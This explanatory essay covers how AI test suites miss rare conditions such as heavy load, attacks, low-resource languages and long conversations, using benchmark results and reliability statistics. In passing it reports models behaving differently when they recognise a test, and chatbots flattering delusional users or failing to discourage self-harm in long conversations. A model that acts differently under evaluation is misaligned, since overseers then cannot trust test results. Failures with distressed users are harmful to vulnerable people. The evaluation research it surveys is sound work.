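# How well AI tests cover rare heavy-load and adversarial conditions

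## What tests sample and what deployment brings

AI developers test their systems before release and use the results to help decide whether a system is fit for use. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, observes that every major AI laboratory now publishes safety tests before it deploys a new model, and that regulators have begun to treat those tests as their main evidence. Test designers choose a sample of hundreds or thousands of tasks, but the released system may receive millions of other requests. Some arrive when the service is overloaded, and some come from people trying to make the system misbehave. The value of a good test result depends on how well the sample covers these conditions.

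The systems discussed here are mostly language models, programs that learn from large bodies of text to write replies to whatever a user types. Many now work as agents, which can also use tools, for example to search a database or change a booking. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of research on AI risks, describes an "evaluation gap" between how such systems perform in tests before release and how they behave in real use. In one result it cites, models given extra training to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing a user's false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice. Their scores on standard tests still stayed close to those of more reliable models.

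### How a test suite works

A test suite is a collection of items, each a question or task with some way to tell an acceptable answer from an unacceptable one. Testers choose the items and give them to the system, and a grader, which may be a person, a program or another language model, decides whether each output counts as a failure. The pass rate is the share of items on which the system behaves acceptably. A language model picks its words partly at random, so it can pass an item on one run and fail it on the next. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, therefore recommends several trials per item.

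*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests an agent as a customer service representative for a shop or an airline. In the shop version, the agent must follow a policy document and has 15 tools for looking up or changing records in a database of 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders. A second language model plays the customer, working from an instruction that the agent cannot see. In one item, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the rules allow only the return or the exchange, she wants whichever saves more money, and she wants to hear both amounts. When the conversation ends, a program checks that the shop's database matches the one correct final state and that the agent's messages contain the figures 54.04 and 41.64. The agent must pass both checks.

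The shop has 115 such tasks and the airline has 50. GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, passed about 61% of the shop tasks and 35% of the airline tasks. Newer models have come out since, but researchers still use the test design. *Counsel* (2026) took its customer-service data from the 115 shop tasks. *Rollout-Time Intervention* (2026) used a successor, τ²-bench, which adds a telecoms company and still measures the share of conversations that end with the customer's request fully met.

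Automatic grading narrows the range of customers a test can include, because a program can check the database only if there is a single right answer. Yao and colleagues therefore rewrote each customer's instruction until only one outcome was possible, and they ran every shop task more than 40 times to catch ambiguities. This leaves out customers who are undecided or would accept either of two solutions. The grader also misses some policy violations. An agent that issues a return without first asking the customer to confirm breaks the shop's policy but can still pass. The simulated customers are another weakness. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) describes such customers in its subtitle as "unreliable proxies" for human ones.

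### Where the inputs come from

τ-bench is a benchmark, that is, a fixed set of items that different teams can run on different systems and compare. The items may come from experts, from a language model that generates them, or from records of real use. WildBench, one of the benchmarks that *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) examines, draws on more than a million logged conversations between users and chatbots. Benchmarks are popular because they are quick and repeatable. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) accepts that they cannot serve every purpose, and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* recommends them particularly to organisations short of time, expertise or money.

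In red teaming, people or programs search for inputs that make the system fail. They can try only what they think of and have time for, and the number of failures they find does not show how often ordinary users will encounter one. In a beta test, the developer lets a limited group of outsiders use a nearly finished system for their own purposes. Their inputs are closer to those of real customers than any list of test items is, but a few thousand volunteers will seldom bring a service sized for millions to full capacity.

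In a pilot called ARIA 0.1, NIST (2025) tried several of these sources side by side on chatbots for three jobs, including meal planning and trip planning. For the fixed test, the meal planner got eight prepared prompts about hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July, with complications such as a nut allergy or a $50 budget. Red teamers were told to make it produce recipes with forbidden ingredients. Field testers, the closest the pilot had to beta users, were told to plan a meal around their own diet in as many messages as they liked. Annotators then marked the conversations, and NIST turned the marks into risk scores out of 10.

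In NIST's published example results, the trip planner's score from annotators was 0.72 on the fixed prompts, 3.52 with red teamers and 3.06 with field testers. The fixed prompts alone would have made it look nearly free of risk. The meal planner showed the opposite pattern, scoring 6.30 on the fixed prompts, 3.74 with red teamers and 3.56 with field testers. These scores cover only one trip planner and one meal planner, and eight prompts are too few to settle much about a meal planner. Still, both scores changed greatly with the choice of inputs, and red teaming did not always produce the highest score.

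### Conditions of use

The table lists terms for the circumstances in which people use a system, which help describe exactly what a test suite contains. Each term has an example from an invented airline that puts a customer-service assistant on its website. The assistant is a language model that has access to the booking database and hands difficult cases to human staff. The figures in the table are also invented.

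| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | A set of circumstances in which people use a system | A quiet weekday afternoon with normal traffic |
| Share of use | The fraction of all requests that arrive under a given condition | Three messages in every hundred come in on days of mass cancellations |
| Tail condition | A condition with a small share of use but a high failure rate or severe failures | Passengers who travel with medical oxygen: there are few of them, and a wrong answer can strand them |
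| Heavy load | Demand near or above what the model service, its tools or its human helpers can handle | The hour after a storm closes the airline's main airport |
| Adversarial condition | Use by someone who chooses inputs in order to make the system fail | A man who rewords his request again and again to get a refund that his fare does not allow |
| Edge input | An unusual input, at the limits of what the designers planned for, from someone with no bad intent | A customer who pastes in forty pages of old emails and asks the assistant to sort it out |
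| Coverage | The extent to which a test suite contains the conditions of deployment, in enough runs to measure failure in each | A suite with 500 fine-weather conversations and two from storm days covers fine weather only |

A tester can write down an edge input or an attack and add it to the suite, but heavy load depends on the state of the service at a given moment, and the customer's message may be ordinary. Heavy load is also not always rare. If the airline's service is overstretched every Monday morning, heavy load is a good part of normal use. These conditions can also coincide, as when someone attacks the assistant during the storm.

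### Scale, mix and absence

Kaur, in a single-author preprint from a company's research laboratory, lists three requirements a test must meet before it supports any claim about deployment. The sample must be large enough to tell a real difference from chance. The test inputs must represent those of deployment. Success must also extend beyond the particular items, so that a pass reflects a property of the system and not practice at passing. This last requirement raises problems that no choice of test conditions fully removes, such as that models can recognise a test and behave differently in it. The first two requirements concern coverage. This section divides representation in two, because a condition with too few items needs a different remedy from a condition with none. A test suite can therefore differ from deployment in scale, in the mix of conditions, and in the absence of some conditions.

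The simplest difference between testing and deployment is scale. Suppose the airline tests its assistant on 1,000 conversations that perfectly represent real traffic, and 200,000 customers a month then write to it. When a customer has paid with two cards, the assistant sometimes sends the refund to the wrong one. This happens in one conversation in 10,000, so it will affect about 20 customers a month, but the test has only roughly a one in ten chance of including a case. The only problem with this test is its size, and ten times as many conversations of the same kind would raise the chance to nearly two in three.

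A gap of mix occurs when the suite has the right conditions in the wrong proportions. For example, the airline's testers might write mostly items with one request each, while real customers often bring several problems at once, such as a lost bag, a missed connection and a question about meals. (Yao and colleagues found that the agents of 2024 had particular trouble with compound requests.) If such messages make up one in five of the real ones but one in fifty of the test items, the pass rate doesn't reflect the mix of requests the airline receives. Growing the suite from 1,000 to 10,000 items by the same recipe would make the pass rate more precise but leave the proportions wrong.

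The larger suite would at least contain 200 compound requests, compared with 20 in the smaller one. A careful team could label every item with its condition, count failures in each condition separately, and weight the results by each condition's real share of use. This correction requires both the labels and the real shares, so a team that has only the average cannot make it.

Tests can also overrepresent harsh conditions. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues of OpenAI describe the safety suites used across the industry as mixtures of invented, handwritten and real prompts that testers selected because they were difficult, severe or adversarial. They think such suites remain crucial for stress-testing. But a model that fails a fifth of such a suite will not fail a fifth of its users, and the suite alone can't be used to work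 out what share it will fail.

Of the three, absence is the hardest to fix. Suppose a storm closes the airport and ten times the usual number of customers write within an hour. The booking database slows down, some of the assistant's lookups time out, and the human staff who take the hard cases have a two-hour queue. The assistant may now tell a passenger that she has a seat on the morning flight when the change never went through. If all 1,000 test conversations ran with a fast database and an empty queue, they provide no evidence about how the assistant behaves in these conditions, and a million more conversations on the same set-up would add none. Weighting the results can't help either, because none of them come from these conditions.

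τ-bench shows how naturally this happens. Its tools are small programs that act on the database deterministically: the same call on the same data has the same effect every time. The agent can meet an error if it enters a payment method that the customer does not have. It will never meet a booking tool that is slow because thousands of other people are using it. For a benchmark this is good design, because it lets different teams compare models on equal terms, and it leaves heavy load out of the test entirely.

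Official guidance has a similar emphasis. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks testers to reflect the conditions of practical use. In its example, a customer-facing application, the format of the prompts, the style of interaction and the complexity of the tasks should come close to real usage. All three are properties of the request. The document discusses the state of the service elsewhere, as a source of error. A provider may serve a degraded version of a model because of compression, software bugs or a changed configuration, so testers should compare their results with published scores to make sure they have not measured such a version by accident. This is sound advice for measuring what a model can do, but degraded service is one of the conditions the airline's customers will meet.

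On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all suffered outages within about half an hour of each other, according to International Business Times Australia's *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports*. The coding tool Cursor, which runs on models from several providers, also went down, and named the trouble at Grok and Claude as the cause. OpenAI attributed its own outage to a routing error, so the day is not an example of heavy load. But it shows how a fault at a model provider reaches customers of a product built on its models, regardless of that product's pass rate in tests.

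Tests can leave out ordinary use as well as rare or dramatic conditions. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) discusses a medical test in which language models diagnosed conditions with 95% accuracy when given the complete patient information in a single prompt. The test therefore assumed that real users would also supply one clean and complete account, and would then follow the model's instructions perfectly.

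When a condition is missing from the tests, someone has to create it deliberately by slowing the database, filling the queue or recruiting people to attack the assistant. Even then, the tests may cover separately conditions that occur together in deployment. A storm that overloads the airline's servers also shifts customers' questions from baggage allowances to hotel vouchers and missed connections. If a team sends its usual test conversations to a deliberately overloaded server, it will learn how the assistant handles baggage questions under heavy load, but not how it handles the questions customers ask during a storm.

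## How an average pass rate hides concentrated failures

Suppose the airline's team has created the conditions that its first tests lacked, and now knows how often the assistant fails in ordinary use, under heavy load and under attack. If every request falls under exactly one condition, these figures combine into an overall failure rate:

overall failure rate = the sum, over all conditions, of (share of use × failure rate in that condition)

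The pass rate is 100% minus this sum. This formula holds for any system and any way of dividing up its use, provided the conditions do not overlap and leave nothing out. An attack during a storm, for example, would need its own row or a rule that assigns it to one of the others. The table gives an example with invented figures.

| Condition | Share of use | Failure rate | Failures per million requests | Share of all failures |
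|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use | 99% | 0.1% | 990 | 41% |
| Heavy load | 0.9% | 10% | 900 | 38% |
| Attack | 0.1% | 50% | 500 | 21% |
| Total | 100% | 0.239% | 2,390 | 100% |

The assistant passes about 99.8% of requests, but heavy load and attack, which together make up 1% of use, cause about 59% of the failures. A manager who sees only the pass rate will probably be pleased and miss this. The breakdown also helps the team decide what to fix. Halving the failure rate in ordinary use would lower the overall rate from 0.239% to about 0.19%, while cutting the rate under heavy load from 10% to 1% would lower it to about 0.16%.

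This concentration can be measured with the disparity ratio, which *Not All Irregularity Is Equal* (2026) defines as a group's share of the errors divided by its share of the data. A ratio above 1 means the group has a disproportionate share of the errors. In the table, the ratio is about 42 for heavy load and about 209 for attack. The paper itself is about two systems that inflect Japanese verbs. Both averaged about 97% accuracy over five training runs, with errors clustered in a few rare kinds of verb.

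### When the mix changes

When the storm closes the airport, heavy load makes up 60% of requests for a few hours, attack stays at 0.1%, and ordinary use falls to 39.9%. The overall failure rate rises to about 6.1%, or one request in 16, roughly 25 times its usual level. This rise comes entirely from the change in shares, because the failure rate within each condition is the same as before. Someone who knew only the average pass rate of 99.8% could not have predicted it.

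Benchmarks also have a mix of questions, but their makers seldom choose it with deployment in mind. Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, treat a benchmark score as an average over subject areas, weighted by the number of questions in each. They ran 36 models on 19 multiple-choice benchmarks and grouped questions on which a model made similar predictions. Then they thinned the over-represented groups and scored the models again. Accuracy shifted substantially on PubMedQA, a biomedical benchmark, but stayed about the same on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions. They thinned the uneven benchmarks more heavily, which could explain part of the contrast, but the result suggests that a score on an uneven benchmark depends partly on how many questions of each kind its makers happened to collect.

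### When the better model depends on the load

The airline is choosing between two models. Model A fails on 0.1% of ordinary requests and 10% of those under heavy load, while model B fails on 0.3% and 1%. For simplicity, this comparison excludes attacks. If h is the share of requests that arrive under heavy load, A's overall failure rate in per cent is 0.1 × (1 − h) + 10 × h, and B's is 0.3 × (1 − h) + 1 × h. The two rates are equal when h is 0.2 / 9.2, or about 2.2%.

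| Share of use under heavy load | Model A fails | Model B fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.10% | 0.30% |
| 0.9% | 0.19% | 0.31% |
| 2.2% | 0.32% | 0.32% |
| 10% | 1.09% | 0.37% |
| 60% | 6.04% | 0.72% |

In a test suite without heavy load, A would fail a third as often as B. A is also the better choice by this measure at the airline's usual heavy-load share of 0.9%. During the storm, however, A fails more than eight times as often as B. B becomes the better choice at a low share of heavy load because A's advantage in ordinary use is 0.2 percentage points, while its disadvantage under heavy load is 9 points.

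### When some failures cost more than others

So far every failure has counted the same. In practice one customer gets a wrong answer about the size of a cabin bag and another spends the night at the airport. A third factor takes care of this:

expected cost per request = the sum, over all conditions, of (share of use × failure rate × average cost of a failure)

Suppose a failure costs $10 in ordinary use, $200 under heavy load, because the passenger misses a flight and needs a hotel, and $400 under attack, because the airline pays a false refund. At the shares and failure rates in the first table, a million requests produce losses of $9,900 in ordinary use, $180,000 under heavy load and $200,000 under attack. Ordinary use accounts for 41% of the failures but less than 3% of the losses, and attacks produce the largest losses despite causing the fewest failures.

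The choice between the two models also changes. If we again ignore attacks, B becomes cheaper once heavy load exceeds about 0.11% of use, far below the 2.2% at which it starts to fail less often than A. At the usual heavy-load share of 0.9%, A therefore fails less often than B but costs about four times as much.

The costs are the weakest part of this calculation. A team can measure shares and failure rates, at least in principle, but it has to choose the costs. An average cost can also hide one disaster among many minor failures. Some harms should not be given a dollar figure, and in those cases a team can count severe failures separately.

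OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. A chatbot that mishandled all of those messages and no others would have a pass rate of 99.95%, even though its failures would be very severe. The share is higher when counted by user. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations that show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. For possible psychosis or mania, the estimates are 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages. OpenAI warns that such conversations are hard to detect and that its estimates may change significantly.

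Multiplying these shares by failure rates from OpenAI's published tests would not reliably estimate failures in average traffic. *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the October 2025 version of OpenAI's default model scored 0.926 on a mental-health test, up from 0.273 for the August version. OpenAI built the test around cases that its existing models handled badly, and it states that the error rates do not represent average traffic.

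### Groups that nobody has labelled

This arithmetic depends on labelled test items. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) describes what can happen without the labels. It uses "hidden stratification" for data that contain unrecognised subsets of cases, on which a model may do much worse than its average.

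Their clearest case is a model that looks for a collapsed lung in chest X-rays. A radiologist who reviewed the model's errors found that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition. The researchers then labelled every collapsed lung in the test set as having a drain or not. They measured the chance that the model ranks an X-ray with the condition above one without it, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The model scored 0.87 overall, with 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for those without.

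The model had probably learned, in part, to look for the chest drain used to treat a collapsed lung. About 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had one, so this shortcut did little harm to the average. But the model did worst on untreated patients, who most needed the diagnosis because an untreated collapsed lung can kill.

A hip-fracture model in the same study caught 98.1% of 643 fractures but only 91.1% of the 81 "cervical" ones, a type defined by the location of the break. Cervical fractures made up 13% of cases but about seven of the roughly 12 misses. These numbers are small, though Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found the difference statistically significant.

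Breaking results down by group can still hide concentrated failures if the, groups are poorly chosen. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* reports on models that detect retinopathy, a disease of the retina, in photographs of the eye. The rate of missed cases differed by 3% between men and women and by 43% between patients aged 18–40 and those aged 60–80. A team that broke its results down by sex alone would have found little to worry about.

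This problem is worse for language models because the range of possible requests is much wider. *BehaviorBox* (2025) points out that it is often hard to know in advance which groups of inputs matter. One answer is to let a program search for them. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried a simple version, clustering X-rays by the model's internal representation of them. It worked fairly well for chest drains, which appeared in 17% of cases in the high-error cluster and 84% in the low-error cluster, but it barely separated the known subsets in a set of bone X-rays.

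An automatic search that tries thousands of combinations will also find some that have high error rates by chance. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026) gives examples from tests of language models. In one, the search used three properties to define a group of long-document questions with a 93% error rate. The paper treats such groups as candidates rather than confirmed findings. To confirm one, a team would have to write new items of the same kind and see whether the model fails on those too.

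Medicine has done more than AI benchmarking to address this problem. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* recommends marking the subsets within test sets, and describes evaluation by subset as an important requirement for approval by the US Food and Drug Administration. Standard leaderboards for language models rarely report results by subset, according to *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026).

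### Differences between languages

Requests are easy to label by language, and researchers have used these labels to show how much a model's safety can vary between groups of users. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reports a 2024 finding by Deng and colleagues that requests in languages with little training text drew harmful content about three times as often as requests in well-resourced languages, even when users weren't trying to get round the safeguards.

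*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on 75 harmful requests in English and in machine translations into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. The model gave no unsafe replies in English and 35 in the 375 attempts in other languages, a rate of 9.3%. An English-only suite would have found no failures. If 95% of such requests came in English, a suite with the same proportions would also look reassuring, with an overall unsafe rate under 0.5%. A second model judged the replies, and no Yoruba speaker checked those in Yoruba, so the figures for single languages are rough.

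Larger developers seem to have closed much of this gap, at least on one test. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026) repeated an older multilingual safety test on 13 models released in 2025 and 2026. For the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the difference in unsafe replies between well-resourced and poorly resourced languages was within 1%. This is good evidence that the old figures don't describe current systems.

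An average pass rate does not show how models handle every kind of request. In *IndicSafe*, Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026) gave ten leading models 6,000 prompts on subjects such as caste, religion and health in 12 South Asian languages. The share of safe replies varied by more than 17% across languages, and safety judgements on the same prompt agreed across languages only 12.8% of the time. Some of the disagreement arose because models refused harmless questions in one script and answered them in another. A test suite that counts only dangerous replies will miss these refusals, which leave users with an unhelpful assistant.

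### Failures in long conversations

Long conversations take a lot of work to write and grade, so test suites contain few of them. Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026) note in *"AI Psychosis" in Context* that even studies of repeated exchanges with distressed users have typically stopped after 8 to 20 turns, while the harmful conversations in case reports can run to hundreds or thousands of exchanges.

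A model can also go wrong as soon as a user spreads a request over more than one message. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) took 600 instructions from existing benchmarks and split each into pieces. One math problem describes a boy who makes 20 snowballs an hour while two melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user first asks how long until he is ready, then gives the numbers one message at a time. A language model played the user. The researchers tested 15 models on the whole and split versions, ten times each, in more than 200,000 simulated conversations.

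Performance fell by 39% on average, and every model did worse. GPT-4.1 went from 93% to 46% on database queries and from 97% to 73% on writing code. When the researchers instead gave the models all the pieces at once as a list, performance stayed at about 95% of the original level, so the rewording explains little of the fall. The models' best runs got only 16% worse, but the gap between good and bad runs of the same task more than doubled. Laban and colleagues observed that models often guessed at the missing details, answered too early and then stuck with that answer.

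The models date from 2025 or earlier, and the user is simulated. The simulated user reveals at most one fact per message, which makes the task harder than it would be with most real users, but it always supplies everything the model needs in the end, which makes the task easier. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, dispute the diagnosis, attributing the fall to a breakdown in communication between user and model rather than a lack of ability. They reduced the fall considerably by adding a component that rewrites the user's messages as one explicit instruction. This is useful to someone building a product, but the test result still stands because a customer of a product without that component would still get the wrong answer.

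Such failures are more serious when they affect the user's safety. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (26 August 2025) says that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in common, short exchanges, and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". For example, ChatGPT correctly points to a suicide hotline when someone first mentions intent, but after many messages it may give an answer that goes against the safeguards. The statement came in the same week as news of a lawsuit by the parents of a 16-year-old. They say that ChatGPT assisted in his suicide, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Admits Safety Controls 'Degrade,' As Wrongful Death Lawsuit Grabs Headlines*. OpenAI's statement is an unusually direct admission from a developer that a safeguard that works in the conditions most people meet can fail in a rarer one.

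Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) have since measured something similar in newer models in *DelusionEval*. They collected 589 stretches of conversation from 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm while using chatbots, and had each model write the next reply. When they added 350 earlier messages from the same conversation, the models failed to discourage self-harm in users with suicidal thoughts 41.1% of the time, up from 30.0%. The longer context had no clear effect on some other failures, such as flattery or helping a user to do harm.

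Moore and colleagues chose stretches in which the original chatbot had behaved in the ways they wanted to study, and all of them come from 18 people, so the 30% and 41% are not failure rates for distressed users in general. A language model also did the grading, with 77.9% accuracy against human annotators. The rise with length is more informative than either percentage.

Long conversations can make some models riskier and others safer. Nicholls and colleagues used a single conversation of 116 turns in which a researcher played a man who comes to believe that reality is a simulation. They gave five models none of the conversation, the first 50 turns or all of it, then sent the same worrying messages and had human raters judge the replies. GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro were the riskier models and tended to get worse as the history grew, while Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant intervened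 more strongly. A test with single messages would therefore have underestimated the risk from the first three models and overestimated it for the other two. However, the study covers only one storyline, and *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) criticises its loosely controlled script and small number of models.

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that its latest models stayed more than 95% reliable in long conversations it had selected as likely to go wrong. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reported in May that, on a different measure, safe responses in long conversations had improved by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of harm to others. Both sets of figures come from the company's own tests. The May announcement gives no starting rate, so outsiders can't work out how often the safeguards still fail.

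### When an average is enough

If test items arrive in the same proportions as real requests, the average pass rate in the test is a fair estimate of the pass rate in deployment, and the breakdown does not improve that estimate. One could therefore object that all these examples result from poor sampling. For some purposes, the average is enough. An airline with steady traffic and failures that are all about equally serious can use it alone to forecast next month's complaints.

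A test suite that matches the proportions of real use is poor at measuring performance in rare conditions. With the shares in the first table, 1,000 test conversations would include nine under heavy load and one attack. If the assistant fails 10% of the time under heavy load, it would still pass all nine in about 39% of runs of the suite. It is better to test rare conditions far more often than they occur in real use, then weight the results to match their actual share.

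The real share of each type of request also has to stay constant, but some shares change because the system fails. Someone who finds wording that gets them a false refund will use it again and may tell their friends. If attacks grow from 0.1% to 1% of requests, the overall failure rate in the first table nearly triples, even though the assistant hasn't changed. A sample of last month's traffic can't account for this shift.

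Even with a perfect match and a steady mix, the average describes requests, not people. A pass rate of 99.8% would fairly describe everyone's experience if each customer met each condition in the usual proportions. But someone who writes in Yoruba does so every time, and someone deep in a months-long conversation faces the long-conversation failure rate with every message. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026), which concerns language models that stand in for survey respondents, advises researchers to report the result for the worst-served group alongside the average. That result is more accurate than the average for customers in that group.

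## How much testing a low failure rate needs

A team needs enough tests in each condition or customer group to report a failure rate for it. Suppose the airline runs 1,000 test conversations and the assistant passes them all. The team can calculate an upper limit on the failure rate from this result, but not the exact rate.

### The rule of three

Let p be the probability that the assistant fails on any one test. If the tests are independent, so that a failure on one doesn't make a failure on another more or less likely, the probability of no failures in n tests is (1 − p)^n. The higher p is, the less likely a clean result becomes. Statisticians usually reject any value of p that would give a clean result less than 5% of the time, so the upper limit is the value that satisfies

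(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, and so

95% upper limit ≈ 3 / n

This is the rule of three. After 1,000 clean tests, the upper limit is 0.3%, so an airline with 200,000 customers a month could still have as many as 600 failures in that time. To show that failures are rarer than one in a million, the airline would need about 3 million clean tests. A single failure raises the limit from 3 / n to about 4.7 / n, so the team would then need about 4.7 million tests in total, with no second failure.

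An assistant that only just meets the target would probably not pass. If it fails once per million conversations on average, it has a 5% chance of getting through 3 million without a failure. An assistant that fails a tenth as often has a 74% chance. Some methods can estimate rare failure rates from far fewer samples, but they require further assumptions.

### Few tests in a rare condition

The limit of 0.3% applies to the mix of conditions in the tests, and the limit for any one condition can be much higher. If heavy load makes up 1% of use, 1,000 randomly chosen conversations will include about ten under heavy load. The rule of three is too rough for so few conversations, but if none of them fail, the exact formula gives an upper limit of 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or 26%, for the failure rate under heavy load.

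This doesn't contradict the overall limit, because 26% of 1% is only 0.26% of all requests. But if a storm raised heavy load to 60% of requests, about 16% of all requests would fail at the same 26% rate.

| Clean tests under heavy load | 95% upper limit on the failure rate there | Random tests needed if heavy load is 1% of use |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 1,000 |
| 30 | 9.5% | 3,000 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 10,000 |
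| 300 | 1.0% | 30,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 300,000 |

A team that can create heavy load on purpose needs only the number of tests in the left-hand column. It can show that the failure rate under heavy load is below 1% with 300 deliberate tests, while random sampling would take 30,000. The difference is larger for rarer conditions. If a condition makes up 0.1% of use, 1,000 random tests have a 37% chance of missing it.

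### Why related items count for less

Test writers often save time by producing several versions of one item. The airline's team might think of 100 situations, such as a refund split between two cards, and word each in ten ways. An assistant that gets one wording wrong will probably get some of the others wrong too, so these 1,000 items contain less information than 1,000 unrelated ones. The effective sample size is the number of independent items that would give an equally precise estimate:

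effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of items, m is the number in each family, and r is the correlation between results within a family. An r of 0 means results within a family are no more alike than results from different families, and an r of 1 means all items in a family pass or fail together.

The formula comes from the variance of an average, which measures how much the average would vary from one sample to another. If the items are independent, the variance of the measured failure rate is the variance of one result divided by n. In a family, each result is correlated with the m − 1 others, which multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1) × r. Dividing n by the same factor gives the effective sample size.

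With 1,000 items in families of ten and r = 0.5, the effective sample size is 1,000 / 5.5, or about 182. If all 1,000 items pass, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 1.6% instead of 0.3%. More wordings would barely help. Fifty wordings of each situation would make 5,000 items with an effective sample size of 196, and no number of wordings could raise it above 200. Doubling the number of situations to 200, with ten wordings each, would raise it to 364.

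The formula's weak point is r, the correlation within families, because a team can't estimate it from a test with no failures. The team has to use results from an earlier version or a harder test, where the correlation may be different. The formula also describes the precision of averages, so it gives only a rough limit when applied to a test with no failures.

### Proving very high reliability

Engineers ran into these limits long before language models, in systems where a single failure could kill many people. One requirement for civil airliners is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculate that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that just meets this requirement still has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

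In the same year, Butler and Finelli calculated in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* how long it would take to test a flight computer with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such a computer would run for an average of about 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before failing. If NASA ran 10,000 copies at once, it would expect to wait 114 years to see one failure.

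Butler and Finelli also considered ways to shorten the test, such as fixing each fault as it appears and extrapolating from the falling failure rate. For one program whose early faults followed a regular pattern, they estimated that finding the last fault that had to be removed would take about 340,000 years. According to Littlewood and Strigini, such figures are so high because engineers find and remove the frequent faults early, which leaves the rare ones. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

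Another approach is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and have the versions vote. If each version independently fails once in a million runs, two will fail together about three times in a trillion runs. But Butler and Finelli report that when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. Different programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. Similarly, if the airline added a second language model to check the first, it could not simply multiply the two failure rates, because both models might misunderstand the same customer.

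Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by another route. They used Bayesian statistics, in which an observer starts with a prior belief about the failure rate and updates it with the test results. For an observer who knows nothing beforehand, they derive

probability of no failure in the next t hours = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

where t₀ is the number of hours the system has already run without failure. After 1,000 clean hours, the chance of another 1,000 is therefore 50%. To have an even chance of a billion clean hours, one would first have to watch a billion. The same formula works approximately for requests. After 1,000 clean test conversations, the airline would have about a 0.5% chance of getting through a month of 200,000 customers without a failure.

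An observer with good reason to trust the system can claim more. But Littlewood and Strigini find that anyone who concludes from 1,000 hours of testing that a system will probably run for a million hours must essentially have believed it already. A developer's record is only modest support. If all ten of its earlier products met their target, the same kind of reasoning gives an 11 in 12 chance that the next one will, assuming it resembles the old ones.

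Mechanical engineers can also test a part under more stress than it will meet in use. Such tests give weaker evidence about software, which fails on particular combinations of events and not simply because some stress is too great. Littlewood and Strigini considered stress tests useful mainly for finding faults. They wrote that engineers did not clearly understand the effects of some kinds of stress, such as load on operating systems.

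*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they are no worse, which is the rule of three with miles in place of tests. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

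That is the best case. If the cars kill people at the same rate as human drivers, estimating that rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet, because an estimate that precise requires about 96 failures. Any system needs about that many failures for the same precision, so an airline assistant that fails once in 1,000 conversations would need about 96,000 test conversations.

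### Replies to these arguments

Nobody has found a way to avoid the large amount of testing that a low failure rate needs, but some systems need less than others. More frequent harms need less testing to measure. Kalra and Paddock found that cars with a perfect record over a few million miles could meet a reasonable standard for injuries or crashes. Prior evidence of safety can also reduce the distance. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) takes account of this evidence with a cautious Bayesian method that needs 69 million miles, compared with the 275 million from RAND, Kalra and Paddock's institute. Once deaths occur, the method can need more miles than the alternatives. In an example with 43 deaths, it needed 10 to 20 times more, and every method needed too many to be practical.

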